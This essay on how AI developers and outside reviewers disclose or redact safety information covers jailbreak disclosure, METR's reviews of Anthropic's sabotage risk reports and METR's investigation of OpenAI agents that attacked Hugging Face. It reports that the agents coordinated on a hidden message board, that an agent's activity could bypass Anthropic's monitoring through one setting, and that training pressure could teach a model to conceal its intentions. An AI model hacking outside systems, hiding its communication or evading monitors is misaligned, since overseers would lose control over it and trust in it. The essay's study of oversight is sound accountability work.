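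OpenAI's testing supports this reply. Its internal testers could read Astra's private reasoning about each attack and the company's full safeguard policies, and OpenAI says this gave them "a significant advantage" in finding weaknesses. Information about how a safeguard works can therefore help an attacker. But the testers had far more information than anyone would learn from a general description.

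Anthropic has published a general description of how it trained its classifiers. It sorted possible uses of its models into those it prohibits, those it might permit despite their relevance to the feared attacks, and those it clearly permits. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. Other developers could use this method to build their own filters, but an attacker wouldn't learn from it which requests fall just inside the boundary.

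Charnock and colleagues think that information about how a developer trains a model to behave will generally not expose specific vulnerabilities, whereas details of classifiers and monitoring may. This is a useful rule of thumb, but a detailed list of the requests OpenAI trained Astra to refuse would also show an attacker which requests it left out.

Kerckhoffs's principle fits the protection of the model itself much better. Someone who stole a model's parameters could run it without any filter. Anthropic disclosed that an employee who needs access to the parameters must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. It also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the model is so large, copying it under this limit would be slow and therefore easier to notice. A thief who knew about these measures would still need the physical key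 and have to move a huge file.

For the filters, developers can follow the spirit of the principle without publishing everything. Larkfield could disclose that a small classifier model screens every request, but keep secret the exact topics it screens for and the score at which it blocks a request. It should then give those details to some of its hired attackers and publish how well the classifier blocked their requests. If the classifier did badly, Larkfield would know that it was relying on secrecy.

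### Disclosing flaws that cannot be fully repaired

Information about where a safeguard currently fails is the most dangerous to publish, and the EU Code lets signatories leave it out of their public summaries. In ordinary software, people who find flaws use coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. The California Report also recommends this practice. The finder publishes the details after an agreed period, often about 90 days. Without a deadline, the maker could keep the flaw secret forever and would have less reason to fix it.

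OpenAI followed this practice for flaws that Astra found in other companies' software. In one test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets, while Sol broke into one. OpenAI published those scores but withheld the names of the affected software because nearly all the flaws were previously unknown. It also withheld product names and technical details after Astra attacked a browser and an operating system, since some users might not have installed a fix. This reason for secrecy goes away as fixes become available and people install them.

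Jailbreaks fit the practice less well because repairs are often partial, and OpenAI calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue". One of Anthropic's methods is to generate many variations of a reported jailbreak and train a classifier to block them. Anthropic says this works well against similar attacks and less well against different ones. It expected simple adjustments to take one to ten days and deeper changes to take weeks or months. Once made, a repair to a model on the developer's own servers protects every user at once, whereas browser users have to install an update.

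A fixed deadline could therefore make a working attack public. Even after a good repair, the same method might work on another company's model, or on an open-weight model that its developer can no longer update. So the deadline should apply only to disclosing that the flaw exists and how serious it is, and the method should be shared only with affected developers and trusted testers until variations of it stop working. Some methods may have to stay secret for years.

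OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks. Such a system could let developers describe how serious a flaw is without explaining how it works. For the attack it only partly blocked, Larkfield could write that a skilled attacker took 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, that the answers it produced had about half the detail of the unprotected model's, and that a repair blocks most but not all versions. Readers would learn much more from this than from a statement that Larkfield has addressed all known problems.

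Anthropic writes in its executive summary that it has "effective remediations available" for the few potentially effective jailbreaks its testers found. This wording leaves open whether Anthropic had applied the remediations and then repeated the attacks, which a reader would want to know.

Developers can usually be more open about gaps in coverage, such as a product or a kind of harm that a safeguard doesn't cover. Anthropic disclosed that its new classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, although the capability threshold behind them also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Without this disclosure, customers and regulators would have believed that the protection was wider than it was. The disclosure might encourage someone interested in another kind of weapon, but knowing about the gap doesn't get that person past the model's other safeguards.

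OpenAI likewise named a programming interface where it does not monitor Astra for unauthorised actions, and explained that the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. Companies that build on Astra need this information to decide whether to add their own monitoring.

### Government testers and published outcomes

Some weaknesses are too dangerous to publish, but the developer shouldn't be the only one to assess them. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers non-public classifiers, which suggests a way to have them assessed independently. If the testers publish only the outcome, readers get an independent judgement without attackers learning the method.

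The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. The article doesn't explain the method, but readers can tell from the result that the weakness was serious. The six-hour figure might encourage attackers, but it also gave OpenAI a strong public reason to repair its safeguards.

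Successful attackers needed 50 hours on average against Anthropic's early classifiers, about eight times as long as testers needed against GPT-5.5's safeguards, but this doesn't show that GPT-5.5's safeguards were eight times weaker. The tests covered different subjects, and government testers may have more skill or better access than members of the public. A published time is useful only with a description of who did the work and what they could see.

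OpenAI updated its safeguards after the institute's finding. The Decoder reports that the institute could not verify the final version because the one it received had a configuration problem. The public had independent evidence of the flaw but only OpenAI's claim that it was repaired. If the institute had waited to confirm a repair before publishing anything, readers would not have known about either. Testers should publish the first result on schedule and mark the repair as unverified.

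Testers who are given access to a model with lowered safeguards can cause harm by accident. On August 3, 2026, the institute told OpenAI about an incident during a routine cyber evaluation. OpenAI has since said that it will review how it handles outside testers' requests for lowered safeguards or internet access, and how it expects them to isolate and monitor their tests. Tighter rules for such tests are reasonable, but if developers refused to lower safeguards at all, testers could no longer tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because a filter blocked it.

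A confidential copy doesn't provide an independent check if only insiders read it. Anthropic has published a redacted version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out the company's safety goals. Anthropic says it removed material to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. The full text goes to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the board's members. Employees can notice a false statement and object, but the list includes no outside reviewer. The word "current" suggests that the security reason for redaction expires once Anthropic has replaced those protections.

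A government tester's published findings deserve more trust if the tester decides what they say. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its text on Sol, and a developer with a similar right over a test of safeguards could withhold the worst result as confidential. The developer should be able to ask the tester to remove a working method of getting past the safeguards, but not the finding that one exists. Larkfield could invite a government institute to attack its classifier for a month on those terms. The institute would publish which version it tested, how long it took to get past the safeguards, how complete the answers were and whether it had retested the repair.

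## Anthropic's redacted risk reports and METR's review of them

Readers of a redacted safety report can see that something is missing, but they can't tell whether the developer removed a real secret or an awkward result. An outside reviewer could tell them, but only if the reviewer had read the full text and was free to comment publicly on the redactions. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR, the nonprofit that later tested GPT-5.6 Sol, to do this for a report on sabotage.

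### The cuts in the 2025 report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a later catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. A model might, for example, hide a weakness in code that a future model could exploit. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released it that October as practice for duties the company might later take on under its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Two reviews were published with the report, one by Anthropic's own staff and one by METR.

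Anthropic removed technical details of how it filters training data, how it trains models and how its model generations differ, as well as the status of some internal research. It marked every cut in place and gave two general reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) calls the redactions relatively small.

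METR received the report with and without the cuts, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on four points:

1. what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much
2. whether METR agreed with the published reasons
3. whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency
4. whether anything removed was material to METR's own disagreements with the report

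The third point resembles the weighing of commercial harm against public benefit that the EU Code's drafters dropped in July 2025. The fourth is the most useful to ordinary readers, who cannot otherwise learn whether the missing passages would change the conclusion.

METR found that the redactions matched the stated reasons and struck a reasonable balance. Anthropic's argument depended partly on Claude Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and on Opus 4.1 being similar to Opus 4. The only change METR asked for was that Anthropic summarise the evidence for these two claims, which it had redacted. The final report discloses that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute (the amount of computing a developer would have needed for the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms) and some details about Opus 4.1. Both stayed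 secret, and METR considered them the only redactions material to its assessment. Readers can now see which part of the argument relies on evidence they can't check.

METR was fairly lenient about commercial secrecy. It accepted that disclosing Anthropic's information "would plausibly benefit its competitors", which a company could claim about almost any fact about training. Judge Bernal had demanded more detail from xAI, though METR had read the redacted passages.

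### What METR could not check

METR could not directly verify the estimates of effective compute. It gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability and that METR knew of every tool that would make the model much more capable. Anthropic completed the list, but METR could not publish the answers. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. It had interviewed one by the time it finished the review, and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

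METR asked whether training put pressure on the model's chain of thought, for instance by penalising the model for writing down bad intentions, which could teach it to conceal them. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

This exchange is the best evidence that outside review improves a report, though it had nothing to do with redaction. Anthropic seems to have made a mistake, which METR exposed by asking a follow-up question. But METR had to think of the question, and a dishonest developer could have repeated its first answer.

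Readers can easily overestimate what such a review checked. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, praises the redaction scheme and says METR "verified the claims" that Anthropic based on confidential evidence. METR checked some of those claims but had only Anthropic's word for others.

METR also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data, although its conclusions about both depended on that judgement. Because Anthropic had never written the explanation, there was no redaction in the text to show that it was missing.

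### The reports of 2026

Anthropic repeated the exercise in February 2026 with a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counts five redactions, each with a footnote. Anthropic attributed four to the protection of intellectual property and one to public safety. METR agreed with the redactions overall but found that one contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. It would also have labelled the last one "public safety and operational security".

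The labels matter because most readers will learn nothing else about the missing text. METR also thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside, but it didn't identify the passage. METR could have cited the footnote number without revealing anything, and readers could then have pressed Anthropic about it.

Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private. METR withdrew or softened some criticisms because of the answers, so the public can see that METR changed its mind but can't see all the evidence that led it to. METR published other answers. Anthropic had used an AI system to scan its training environments for incentives to seek power, and the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. A test of whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and the model probably did worse than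 Anthropic had reported. It's hard to see how either fact would help an attacker or a rival, but METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included them in the report.

Unmarked omissions mattered more in Anthropic's broader Risk Report of February 2026. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any redactions in this report. But the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a survey of 16 employees, and METR again did not judge whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

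Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees it asked believed the model met its threshold, roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR saw the questions and found that the lowest probability anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which could mean 1% or 49%. Anthropic had followed up with five people who at first gave other answers, and it told METR privately that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR therefore called the published result inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

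METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of its own tests and the model's months of public use. It considered the evidence in the report inadequate. A reader who checked only for redactions would have found nothing wrong, because Anthropic had summarised the survey instead of redacting it. The summaries that SB 53 requires have the same weakness. A reviewer should therefore list the unpublished evidence that a conclusion depends on and judge whether the developer had a good reason to withhold each item.

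Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since February 24, has sections on publication and redactions and on the selection, access and work of external reviewers. In its announcement, quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering (2026), Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months "with some redactions". External reviewers are to have "unredacted or minimally-redacted access" and to publish a comprehensive review.

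A "minimally redacted" report may still omit passages that nobody outside Anthropic sees. This may not matter in practice, since METR had the full text of both sabotage reports, but a reviewer who receives an incomplete copy should tell readers. Anthropic also chooses its own reviewers, though in April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve that choice and to request a review. This gives some protection against Anthropic picking a friendly reviewer, but the trust is part of Anthropic's governance.

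### OpenAI's control over METR's text

When Anthropic published its sabotage reports, METR commented on the redactions to Anthropic's text. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR wrote its own text, which OpenAI could redact.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

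OpenAI had deactivated the model mainly responsible for the attack, so METR could not run it. METR could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but not retrieve it directly. METR thinks such investigations need more access than this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

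But OpenAI was generous in other ways. It had planned a two-day visit and invited the researchers back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They began with about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion, and ended with about 1,300, including the agents' raw reasoning.

METR also checked whether the collection was complete. The agents had communicated on a hidden message board, and METR had a separate copy of its contents. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the collection for the agent that had written each one. From this, it estimated that the agents there accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI had said the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign that they weren't. Other reviewers could use the same method wherever a developer keeps two records of the same events,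 because removing files from one would leave traces in the other.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's text except the general scope and terms of the work. Most of the cuts METR describes look minor. OpenAI removed some figures and part of one agent's name, and METR left out the names of outside services that nobody had publicly connected with the attack. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI also limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report had contained more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. Raw reasoning may be useful to rivals, but it isn't obvious why the limit should be thirty. The paraphrases preserve the substance, though readers can't check their tone or accuracy.

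METR opens its report by stating that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This is informative, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of what is important. METR admits in a footnote that it depends on good relations with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI also suggested changes beyond redactions, and METR edited some of the emphasis and tone in response.

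OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its length as 37 pages, compared with 91 for METR's. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm its claims, so OpenAI's statement that the outside assessment informed its own analysis does not imply METR's endorsement.

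### Four ways to publish a review

METR's work at OpenAI was an embedded assessment, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of reporting such an assessment to the public.

| Form of disclosure | What the public learns | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
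| Nothing | Not even that a review took place | No public pressure to fix problems |
| A statement that a review took place | The company, the purpose and the dates | Readers may assume that the company passed |
| A summary report | Also the scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Readers can't assess the evidence |
| A detailed report | Also the methods, evidence, reasoning and open questions | More work, and more risk of exposing something sensitive |

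They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, followed by the company's explanation of which recommendations it will adopt and why it rejects any others.

They separate redaction from editorial control of the text. The developer gets a limited time to point out factual errors and request the removal of sensitive information. The evaluator decides everything else, including which findings to include and how strongly to word them, and states whether any redaction affects the conclusions. If an evaluator found that Larkfield's monitoring misses a third of its AI agents' activity, Larkfield could ask her to redact the setting that causes the gap, but not the finding itself.

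Charnock and colleagues sometimes say the developer can "request redactions" and sometimes describe a narrowly defined right to redact. The difference would matter in a dispute, because a developer with a right to redact wouldn't need the evaluator's agreement. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing any disagreement the two sides can't resolve. That would work if the evaluator could at least name the topic of the disputed passage and explain why she thought the public should see it.

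They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would be most likely to use the clause when the findings were bad, and the public would then learn only the purpose and dates. They conclude that developers should guarantee not to block publication.

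In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access. The evaluators would have desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

Amodei also proposed that developers be allowed to redact information that was security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but not to remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Of these grounds, legal privilege, which mainly protects communications between lawyers and clients, needs the closest scrutiny. If Larkfield had its lawyers commission every inquiry into an accident, it might claim that the results were privileged. The evaluator should still be free to publish what she has established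 from other evidence.

An evaluator can have good access and still not control what it publishes. METR read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts at OpenAI but could not publish a non-public fact from them if OpenAI objected. Anthropic and OpenAI should therefore publish their agreements with evaluators, or at least the clauses on redaction, vetoes and early termination. Those clauses contain no trade secrets worth protecting, and without them readers can't tell how free an evaluator was.

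### Dependence on the developer

A reviewer who offends a company may not be invited back. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data. Access probably influences METR more than money does, since METR could not do this work without access.

METR's review of the February Risk Report is good evidence that a dependent reviewer can still be critical. Under a pilot arrangement, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. METR told readers that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that one of Anthropic's published results was wrong, and Anthropic let the review appear without redactions. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way, so outsiders could have asked what happened to it if Anthropic had vetoed publication.

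That protection was missing from METR's pilot study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR did not need the companies' approval for the report as a whole, which it considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But it mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

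Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed. Rotation may be impractical because few people are qualified, in which case evaluators' colleagues who are not based at the company could review the findings. Under all of these measures, the company still grants the access. A regulator that chose the reviewer and could require the company to admit her would remove most of her dependence on the company, but the current pledges are voluntary.

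### Confidentiality agreements and leaks

METR signed a nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic and considers review before publication reasonable to expect, given what it was shown. It reworded one minor criticism in the Opus 4.6 review to reveal less about how training had changed since the previous model. It told readers about the rewording and said the information was not essential to any major conclusion.

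An agreement that works like this does the public little harm. A veto is far more dangerous because it covers conclusions as well as secrets, and METR wants future agreements to drop it. Evaluators also need a way to report a serious danger that the company refuses to address. Charnock and colleagues propose going first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and in exceptional cases to a government. They also want agreements to preserve whistleblowing rights, though SB 53 gives outside testers none. In the EU, the AI Office already receives the full Model Report, so officials there depend less on what an evaluator is allowed to say.

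Industry groups cited the risk of leaks, among other arguments, when they opposed audits in California, and embedded assessments increase that risk in some ways. An evaluator in the building may overhear a conversation about an unreleased model, and employees may tell her things they would never put in writing. She could remember much of this and take it to a competitor.

Charnock and colleagues reply by citing precautions from other fields. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on secured computers and take no copies away. Some senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. With similar rules, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a rival directly. Working on site can also be safer than testing remotely, because the developer doesn't have to send sensitive access credentials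 over the internet. These arguments are sensible but rest on experience in other industries. Charnock and colleagues describe only two embedded assessments at AI companies, too few to show how often evaluators would leak confidential information.

Courts can also force the disclosure of secrets. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a judge could order an evaluator to hand over its notes. An agreement can require the evaluator to warn the developer and ask the court to keep the material confidential. The evaluator shouldn't promise more than that, because people harmed by a model may have a good claim to the evidence.

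The developer must also weigh the risk of a leak against the risk of leaving a weakness undiscovered. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. He found that changing one setting could let an agent's activity bypass the monitoring, a flaw that METR thought an outsider would have been very unlikely to spot. He also found another flaw, which Anthropic fixed in less than a day. He could have leaked either one, but both existed before he arrived, and an employee or one of the monitored agents might have found them first.
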